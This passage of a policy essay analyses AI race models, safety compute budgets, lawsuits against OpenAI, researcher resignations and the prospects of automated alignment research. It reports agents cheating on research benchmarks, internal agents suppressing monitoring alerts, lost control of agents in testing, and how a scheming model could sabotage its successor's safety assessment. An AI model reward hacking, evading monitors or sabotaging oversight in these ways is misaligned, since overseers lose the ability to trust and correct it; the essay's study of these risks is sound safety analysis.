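Information does a great deal of harm when two teams compete but very little when five do, because five teams already behave dangerously without it. In this setting, adding rivals is much worse than informing them. That ranking can change under other settings, and Armstrong and colleagues find that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill and enmity both matter little.

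The result about information also depends on the model's assumption that the slightest lead wins the whole race with certainty. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* relaxes that assumption and varies how much a small lead improves a competitor's odds. Competitors who learn about their rivals may then find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and race harder. The AI industry looks more like a race in which a small lead is not decisive, since several companies have held the lead at different times and those behind still have customers.

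Time matters as well. Armstrong's teams choose once, whereas real companies watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate g. Full speed is 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, two firms that start level at the threshold do better by pacing together than by racing together when

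effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the firms give up by advancing only as fast as safety does. If safety advances at half of full speed and joint progress adds 10 percent a year to profits, pacing is better for both firms once the yearly hazard of racing reaches 5 percent. Firms may still race. At low hazard, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies. At intermediate hazard, racing and pacing are both stable, so firms can get stuck in a race that neither wants. Racing stops being a stable outcome only at high hazard.

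Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, so a company that pays for mitigation research reduces the danger directly and also makes restraint easier for everyone. But Fudenberg and Koh take the rate of safety progress as given, so nobody in their model decides whether to pay for it. They also reverse the lesson about secrecy. If a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts, which makes an agreement to pace harder to keep. Information about rivals is therefore useful when firms can use it to hold one another to an agreement, even though it is dangerous when they can only use it to undercut one another.

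### Racing for a prize of negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at or above the human level. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. If more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

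Their most striking result is that above a certain number of companies, all of them keep racing although the expected value of winning is negative. Some made-up numbers show how this can be rational. Say that AGI brings disaster with a probability of 30 percent, whoever builds it. A disaster costs every company 100, and a successful winner gains 40. Winning is then worth

0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 = −2.

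A company would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it wants to be the one that wins the prize. The expected loss from disaster is 30 whether the company or a rival wins, so even a much greater danger would not by itself persuade a company to leave the race. Tan reaches a similar conclusion about rival states in *The Suicide Region*.

According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it. It also gives them a selfish reason to support rules that bind the whole industry. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many companies there are. More resources can lower the risk when there are few companies, since they use part of the extra resources for safety, and raise it when there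 are many.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company that can credibly commit to more safety and less speed should lead its competitors to slow down too, which may leave all of them better off. Anthropic argued roughly the opposite when it dropped its promise to pause, saying that others would press on and set the pace. Both could be right, since the benefit depends on rivals believing the promise and on their caring more about being beaten than about getting ahead. The theory is also hard to test with a promise that a company can revise whenever it becomes burdensome.

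### When cheaper compute makes AI less safe

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, bring in the price of compute. Each developer buys compute and splits it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. Performance p and safety s (measured as the odds against the developer causing a disaster) follow

p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ),

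where X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute used for each, and A and B are constants. The important quantity is θ, which says how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. If a developer doubles both uses of compute, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at one half, that is a fall of 16 percent if θ is 1.5, and a rise of 19 percent if θ is 0.5. Accordingly, when the developers are identical, dearer compute improves safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

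This condition could in principle be measured. More compute for everyone helps if safety methods improve faster with compute than the task of making models safe grows. The rate at which safety methods improve is unfavourable if, as METR's reviewers thought, the limits of today's models protect people more than the mitigations do. But nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier models, and it presumably differs between mitigations. For example, a classifier may scale very well while the detection of hidden goals scales badly.

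Jensen and colleagues also ask which developers a cloud provider or government should subsidize with cheap compute. A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because competitors no longer threaten that developer and it can focus on safety. But a small subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often reduces safety, because the rivals cut corners to keep up. A small subsidy helps only if the developer is much more careful than its rivals, and even then the benefit depends on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computer at a finite number of points rather than proving them.

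All of these models leave out a lot. They treat safety as a single quantity that a company can invest in, although a classifier for weapons questions and a test for deception protect against different things. None of them makes much allowance for mitigations that also improve the product. In Armstrong's model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but the attack on Hugging Face began inside an evaluation and had nothing to do with who was ahead. Most of the models also treat a company as a single actor with one aim, which is a poor description of OpenAI during its leadership dispute in November 2023. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) attributes unsafe choices to falling behind, which gives the general idea some experimental support, but its idealised race shares many of the models' simplifications.

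### Customers, courts and the White House

The race models allow for markets that reward safety. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, θ can be low or even negative when only safe systems sell. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they crashed often. Businesses that let agents work on their computers have similar reasons to demand reliability. But customers notice only some failures, and they also care about price. Some customers are considering models with public weights, which can be cheaper to run and some people think are safer. A developer that raises its prices to pay for safeguards risks losing these customers.

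California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is trying to penalize unsafe development through the courts. On November 16, 2026, he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls it a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers the public. He wants a judge to order changes in its practices and take away any profits from the risky ones. According to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security.

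The choice of remedies matters because the attack did so little damage. If OpenAI had to pay only for that damage, its budget for mitigation research would hardly change. A claim on its profits could be very large, and a court order could require particular safeguards. Both remedies address risk that has not yet turned into harm, where ordinary liability is weakest. Florida's Department of Legal Affairs wants to hold Altman personally liable in a suit that is mostly about harm to users, including children, and that blames this harm on OpenAI's desire to win the AI race. An executive who could lose his own money has a reason for caution that the company's limited liability would otherwise remove.

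OpenAI replies that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. A spokesman told Boone that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions.

The suit may also discourage mitigation research, because part of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. These include its discovery that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safer not to look for such things, or at least not to write them down. But silence is also risky. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state says that OpenAI admitted to losing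 control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, then obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details. If a court punished the concealment more heavily than the incidents, developers would still have an incentive to do the research. The case is too recent to show whether that will happen.

A government can also act much faster than a court. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* recounts that in June 2026 the White House invoked national security authority to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide. An October 2026 analysis by Lawfare, a legal publication, dates the withdrawal to June 12 and the models' return to July 1. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion, or about $2.4 billion per 19 days. If the two models earned even a fifth of that, the withdrawal cost Anthropic nearly $500 million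 in revenue, more than the $320 million to $390 million that six months of its safety compute may have cost. The threat of another such order could therefore justify a lot of mitigation research, but only if developers can tell which mitigations would keep their models on the market. If the decision looks political or arbitrary, it makes more sense for them to spend the money on lobbying.

### The race to the top

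Anthropic's founders are more hopeful about competition. Amodei writes that the company set out to show that a developer can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", which he calls a race to the top.

In theory, a developer that takes safety precautions puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. Outsiders find it hard to judge whether one company's precautions are good enough, but they can easily see when a rival lacks them. Once a developer publishes its risk thresholds or admits outside evaluators, journalists, customers and officials can ask the others why they have not. The developer has also shown that the measure is affordable and given legislators something tested to copy. Recruitment adds to the pressure, because few people can do research on frontier models and many of them worry about catastrophe. More than 1,300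 computer scientists signed an open letter in favour of pacing AI development. A company with a bad reputation for safety must pay such people more or do without them. The developer that sets the example must be at the frontier, because rivals can ignore a company that doesn't threaten them.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a framework that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month of the Seoul commitments. Anthropic's policy influenced its rivals, although government pressure may also have contributed, since governments had convened the Seoul summit and legal deadlines preceded the fuller frameworks of 2026. Rivals adopted the practice of publishing a framework and the idea of thresholds, but not the most demanding part, a promise to stop unilaterally, which Anthropic itself later dropped.

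Training on human feedback remains the most successful technique to come out of safety research, and everyone adopted it because it made better products. Embedded evaluators will be a harder test of developers' willingness, since they require a company to give up some secrecy and earn it nothing directly. OpenAI had already admitted METR's investigators before Amodei proposed the idea, but only for a short visit after an accident. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support for pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh, but expressing support is easy. Amodei wants governments to require rivals to admit embedded evaluators, so he evidently does not expect his example to be enough.

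Anthropic's participation also adds a strong competitor to the race, which counts against the theory. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, an extra company makes everyone hurry. In that of Jensen and colleagues, strengthening a careful developer reliably helps only if it is much more careful than the rest. Anthropic's best defence is therefore that it is much more careful than its rivals. The published evidence on the companies' efforts is too poor to establish this, and the nearly equal grades that Anthropic and OpenAI received from the Future of Life Institute's panel do not suggest a wide gap. A defender could answer that the gap looks narrow because rivals have caught up, which is what a race to the top is supposed to achieve.

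### Investors

The money at stake mostly pushes developers to move fast. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and must keep improving their models to justify those valuations. She cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years. To earn a profit on that investment, frontier developers have to stay ahead of their competitors.

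Anthropic's prospectus shows how commercial pressure affects the safety budget. Demand for the company's compute has historically exceeded its capacity, according to a passage that Gan cites, so a chip that runs a safety experiment could usually have earned money instead. If the company had idle chips, safety research would cost it little more than electricity and salaries. The long-term commitments that Forlini describes, up to $567 billion for compute, add to the pressure because payments are due whether or not a model is ready for release.

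Investors differ, though, in how much they would lose in a catastrophe. Somebody who owns only Anthropic shares gains from faster development and can lose no more than the price of the shares. A pension fund that owns a slice of the whole stock market also holds the banks, hospitals and power companies that a catastrophe would damage. Such a fund would want the developer to buy the $500 million mitigation in the earlier example, even at a loss. These funds have a financial interest in mitigation research that a founder or a venture investor lacks. But they seldom control a company, and no investor can press for a larger share of resources for safety while developers publish so little about the current share.

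Going public clearly helps safety in one way, because a company must describe its risks to investors and can be sued for misleading them. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed releases for safety. Shareholders who bought after reading this will find it harder to complain about future delays.

### Who can say no

A developer's senior managers decide how much compute each team gets. As OpenAI's Superalignment team found, managers can deny a team the chips it needs without formally breaking a promise to it. Safety researchers can argue for more compute, but their position in the organisation affects who listens.

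OpenAI changed that position in 2026 by moving its safety work inside its research division. Johannes Heidecke, who had led the Safety Systems team, left at about the same time. According to The Next Web, Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, argued that the move would give safety staff a say in decisions about a model from the start, instead of having them inspect it just before launch. Critics answered that a safety team that reports to the head of research is less independent and less able to delay or block a product. Both points seem right. A team inside research may get more compute and earlier access because it is closer to the people who allocate chips and plan training runs, but a separate team is better placed to demand more time before a launch. Much depends on whether the safety team's manager is also responsible for launch dates, because the team would then need permission for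 a delay from the person it would inconvenience.

Boards and other governing bodies oversee the managers. In 2024, OpenAI gave a board committee the authority to delay model launches. In 2023, Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was to gain the power to choose most of the company's directors. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can also defend a costly precaution in court more easily than an ordinary company could. These are mostly powers to block actions or replace people. Trustees don't set the compute budget, and a body that can only veto a launch will rarely do so, because each veto is a public crisis.

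The one major test of such a body went badly for it. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not in practice run the company afterwards. The episode also showed that staff have a great deal of influence when they act together. They used it to restore Altman, and many of them held shares whose value depended on him.

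### Leaving and staying

Two researchers who left their companies in 2026 drew public attention to the pressures inside them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after four months there, having done research for about three years in all at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he said that the two companies were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly. His post drew more than 115 million views. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had given up shares that would have vested two months later, though he still held some in OpenAI.

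That sacrifice makes him easier to believe, and it also shows how pay can keep people quiet. His evidence about Anthropic was milder than the headlines, as he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared what would come next, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in oversight. He also described a sometimes excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China that helped colleagues justify pressing on. The race models would predict this, with each company treating its rivals' recklessness as a reason to hurry.

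Anthropic made no official reply at first, according to The Next Web, but its alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). Hubinger stayed in his job, so two people at the same company agreed about the danger but drew opposite conclusions about where to work.

Before leaving OpenAI, David Robinson spent three and a half years there and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that the company hurries from one launch to the next with too little room for care, and that AI developers need the rigour of nuclear power plants. He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, and repeated to NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI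 safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

Robinson's main argument, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays from TechCrunch, is against relying on trial and error. OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Robinson says that this guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures grow as the models do. If each launch had a 10 percent chance of a serious failure, the probability of at least one in 12 launches would be 72 percent. Trial and error was arguably a good way to learn while a serious failure meant only brief embarrassment, but it is not tolerable when one failure could be a catastrophe, because it works only if the company and everyone else survive the errors. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This may well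 be true, but Robinson's objection was that improving after each failure is the wrong method.

Other safety staff have also left. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* lists Chloé Bakalar, reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, and Josh Achiam, who once led its Mission Alignment team. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak. Nobody has reported a link between those dismissals and Robinson's departure, but employees wondering whether to speak up will have noticed the dismissals.

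On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, issued an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The case for leaving is that safety staff make a company look respectable, help it ship models it might otherwise have to hold back, and do some research that makes the models stronger. Outside, they can speak freely and work for evaluators or governments. They may also keep some influence over the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, told Mills that companies have since invited him to speak to their staff, and that he finds those staff in a constant state of "conflicted feelings" about their work. He thinks that those who work on scaling AI "are doing something wrong", a criticism that applies less to colleagues who build safeguards.

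One argument for safety-minded employees to stay at a developer is that they have access to the strongest models and to records of how those models have misbehaved, which outsiders see only by invitation. They can also notice a dangerous shortcut before launch, and if they leave, their replacements may care less about safety.

Much of the disagreement is about how well a developer could replace a researcher who leaves. Suppose a researcher does 10 units of useful mitigation work a year inside a developer and could do 4 outside. If the company replaces her with someone who does 7, her departure removes 3 units inside and adds 4 outside, a net gain of 1. If it doesn't replace her, the net loss is 6. Skilled people are scarce, so the loss of 6 may be closer to the truth for a leading researcher, and the gain of 1 for a recent graduate with many equally able competitors.

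This calculation leaves out the effect on the company, which Bengio's supporters would care about most. A developer can easily absorb one resignation, but many at once could slow it down or shame it into giving those who remain more compute and time. The precedent at OpenAI is discouraging, since Kokotajlo estimated that about half of its safety staff left in 2024, yet two years later the person who led the writing of its safety reports resigned because he thought the company was still moving too fast. But those employees left one by one, for different reasons and without a shared demand. Nobody has tried a coordinated departure with a specific condition for returning, such as a published share of compute for safety, which would put a different kind of pressure on the company.

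## Can developers wait and let AI systems do the safety research?

Losing a few safety researchers would matter much less if AI systems could soon do their work. A developer might even conclude that it should put capability first, because stronger models will do safety research much faster than people can.

### The argument for waiting

Suppose that making a new generation of models safe takes 100 researcher-years of work, and a developer has ten people to do it. In two years, AI tools will make each of them ten times as productive. If they start now, they finish 20 researcher-years of work before the tools arrive and the other 80 in just under ten months afterwards. If they wait, they finish all 100 in the year after the tools arrive. Starting two years early therefore brings the finish forward by only about ten weeks. If the ten people could have used those two years to bring the tools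 forward by more than ten weeks by working on capability, waiting would have produced the safety research sooner.

In July 2023 OpenAI made automating alignment research its official plan. Its Superalignment team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then run at enormous scale to work out how to align more capable systems. But OpenAI did not plan to wait for such a system before investing in safety research, and promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then.

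AI developers have continued to pursue automated alignment research since the Superalignment team ended. Anthropic now presents it as a way "to let safety research keep pace" as AI begins to build itself, and Leike, formerly of Superalignment, co-authored an Anthropic project on it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that thousands of automated researchers could in principle "compress months of human research into hours". OpenAI's Altman has said he expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

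### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic estimates, using its R&D automation index, that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. According to IT之家, Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorting them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude analyzed how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role in them.

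The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. In between, AI assists, then collaborates, then leads. At AL4, it completes most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. In August, Claude worked at the collaboration level or higher on more than 90 percent of the measured work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

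An index of this kind can jump when the underlying change is small. For example, each task might be scored from 0 to 100 for automation and counted as led by AI above 70. If a quarter of the tasks moved from 65 to 75, the index would rise from 0 to 25 percent, while the average score rose by only 2.5 points. The index also covers research and development as a whole, so it cannot show how much of the safety research is led by AI.

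Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI does some parts of research well, such as writing code and making it run faster. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase. In one recurring test, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

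Claude is less impressive at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another Claude, which could see how each session turned out, compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion of the best November 2025 model 51 percent of the time, and that of the best April 2026 model 64 percent of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, this shows improvement over time but does not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

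### How much faster the research goes

A small METR team studied this question for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, using internal data and about 15 staff interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI. Globaia notes in its summary that the gain comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

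Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, but it means readers have to trust METR for much of the support for the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had also been less than forthcoming in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

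*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubling of the pace of progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms requires both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, research speed rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the gain at about tenfold today, though this estimate is very uncertain.

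Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold productivity gain from AI. In March, the median answer in a poll of 130 of them was fourfold. Ryan Greenblatt thought it very unlikely at the time that AI was helping as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast, as he wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR gives AI too much of the credit. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

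software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them K times as much compute for experiments. Progress then becomes K times as fast, with 55 percent of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) coming from labour and 45 percent from compute. If labour's 55 percent share is applied to METR's 80 percent, AI accounts for 44 percent of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not resolve this, because companies use research compute to try out ideas, and most of those experiments never become a finished model.

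The objection depends on how much extra research compute Anthropic added. If it added only the square root of K, AI's share would be 57 percent. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. That spending has grown about fourfold a year on average since 2023, but this alone can't explain why progress sped up recently. For compute to explain the speedup, research compute must have grown faster than it used to, and we can't tell that from total spending. It is also fair to say that AI caused the extra experiments, since nobody would have had time to run them without it. Either way, automated researchers need a lot of compute to be useful, including in safety research.

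### Models that do alignment research

Wen and colleagues gave AI agents a problem that Superalignment had studied in 2023: how to train a strong model using only the supervision of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI that is cleverer than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

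where the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 percent and the ceiling is 80, a student that scores 70 has recovered half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23 percent. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, about 800 hours in total, and recovered 97 percent. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and posted findings to a shared forum. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison slightly favors the agents, because they worked far more hours than the two people and were free to invent new methods, but few developers would turn down such a result at that price.

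The agents' success did not carry over well to new conditions. Their best method, found on chat tasks, recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding. The second-best made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they applied it poorly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data at hand.

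The agents also cheated. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the teacher. In coding, one ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read off the answers. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Limiting how often agents could submit results suppressed the cheating only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

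A second experiment tested failures that developers encounter every day. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 trained models to overcome ten known problems, one at a time, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and only one attempt, so the comparison again favored the agents. Surprisingly, guidance from experienced researchers did not improve the agents' results.

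*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), by contrast, found that people still played a pivotal part when agents had to create benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. The two findings are compatible because an agent fixing a known failure can try something, see the score and try again, while an agent creating a benchmark has no ready-made score to show whether the benchmark measures anything worthwhile.

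### Scoring the work and checking it

That difference seriously weakens the argument for waiting. Anthropic says in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that alignment research, unlike capability research, often involves much "fuzzier" problems. A capability researcher can usually measure whether a program runs faster or a model passes more tests, but a safety researcher testing a frontier model for hidden goals has no known correct answer to check the result against. If AI speeds up measurable work most, it will speed up capability research more than safety research, and a developer that waited for the tools will fall further behind on safety once they arrive.

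Choosing a research direction is a matter of judgment in capability research too, and a good deal of useful safety work, such as reducing the compute that classifiers need, can be scored clearly. Automation should help first with safety work of this kind. Cases are harder when a method passes every available test and people must judge whether the tests were good enough.

Using more agents does not solve this. Suppose that one in ten proposed fixes works, and that an imperfect test passes all of those and a tenth of the rest. If agents propose 1,000 fixes, 100 good ones and 90 bad ones pass. If they propose 100,000, the test passes 10,000 good fixes and 9,000 bad ones, so nearly half of what the developer accepts is still wrong. The developer needs a better test to reduce that share. Wen and colleagues accordingly expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from generating and testing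 ideas to designing evaluations.

*Aligning Autoresearch* includes a benchmark of how well AI agents can locate reward hacks, and current agents do not do it well enough to take over the checking. The researchers in the April experiment could recognise the cheating because they understood the tasks. Anthropic warns that people might lose this ability if models' ideas become so hard to follow that they amount to an "alien science".

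### Trusting a model that may be misaligned

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how developers might hand safety research over to AI systems. People and many copies of one model, Agent N, research how to align its successor, Agent N+1. They then assess its safety by estimating the probability that it is not scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. An honest agent can make mistakes, but a scheming one could make them on purpose. If Agent N+1 passes the assessment, it helps align the next model, and people hand over more of the research each time. The hope is that each model can manage the next step because its successor is only slightly more capable.

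The plan requires that the first model, Agent 0, is not scheming, so developers can't rely on automated research to align that model. Errors can also build up along the chain. If each handover has a 95 percent chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones did, the chance that ten in a row succeed is only about 60 percent. A later model might correct an earlier mistake, but if a misaligned model did the research on its successor, the successor would have little reason to report the problem.

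A developer can benefit from a model without fully trusting it. If a scheming agent proposes a fix and a sound test shows that the fix works, the developer can use it. Trust is essential only where people can't check the answer, and the most important such case is the final safety assessment. A model trying to sabotage the research would do best to sabotage that assessment and do excellent work on everything else.

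### Compute for automated safety research

Compute limits how much an automated safety researcher can do. Suppose AI makes labour ten times as productive in both capability and safety research, and a developer gives capability research ten times as much compute but safety research no more than before. In the model Tadepalli uses, capability research then goes ten times as fast and safety research about 3.5 times as fast. The more automation speeds up research, the worse this imbalance would become.

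The April experiment cost little partly because its models were tiny by commercial standards and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. Its result did not transfer to Sonnet 4, which suggests that safety agents will also need to experiment on large models. They would then compete directly for compute with capability agents, whose work could lead to the next product. A developer that plans to favour safety later would have to do so when compute is worth more than ever, and OpenAI's treatment of Superalignment is a discouraging precedent.

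Safety agents also need early access to the best model. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly stronger model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The restriction would not stop safety researchers from using the new model, so they would have a head start. Amodei has committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment.

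### The AI Futures Project's doubts

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think this is far from enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), they say that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. They doubt that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even allowing for companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because America's lead over China is far shorter than the time they think the work requires. They estimate that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

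The best reply is that people only need to align one model well enough that it can help align the next. Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as how to plan a research project, which would extend automation to problems that have no score. The research might also go much faster. If AI makes safety researchers ten times as productive, a decade's work would take one year with ten times the compute, or a little under three years with no extra compute.

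The reply is persuasive about known failures, where agents have already done well. For the fuzzier problems, it relies on a step that none of these experiments has tested. The best method closed no more than half the gap on coding, which suggests that a general solution is not close. Amodei believes that "it is possible to build AI safely", and he may be right, but the experiments so far support only the narrower claim that agents can find good answers to questions when people already know how to score the answers.

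### What can't wait

Even if the plan is sound, people have to prepare for it by building tests for fuzzy problems. These could include models with planted hidden goals, so that researchers know the right answer and can see whether agents find it. Such tests are hard to build. Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their tasks resistant to cheating, but the agents still found shortcuts the researchers had not anticipated.

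Developers must also align, monitor and contain the first automated researchers before anyone relies on them. The Hugging Face attack showed what can happen when hundreds of agents work together on a badly designed task, and a safety team might one day run thousands. To monitor these systems, developers need to preserve their ability to read models' reasoning. Some of the evidence also takes time to gather. To learn how often its agents' safety claims hold up six months later, a developer has to wait six months.

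Waiting for the right moment to hand safety research to AI systems is risky because that moment is hard to predict. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Developers should therefore decide in advance how much compute safety agents will get and when those agents will get access to a new model.

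Waiting delays the ten-person team longer once preparation is counted. Suppose 15 of the 100 researcher-years are preparation, which people must do unaided before they can hand anything over. A team that starts now finishes the preparation before the tools arrive, while a team that waits must spend its first 18 months on it before it can use them. Waiting therefore delays the finish by about a year and a half instead of ten weeks.

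## How large should the share be, and what should give way?

The best-known target for safety research is a third of AI research and development budgets. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least that much on safety and ethical use in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023). They gave reasons for a large increase but did not derive the fraction. They noted that only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety, and that making models bigger would make them more capable but would not be enough to make them honest or controllable. They also argued that more research might well make progress because so few people had worked on many of the open problems, although nobody knew whether technical work could solve them in time.

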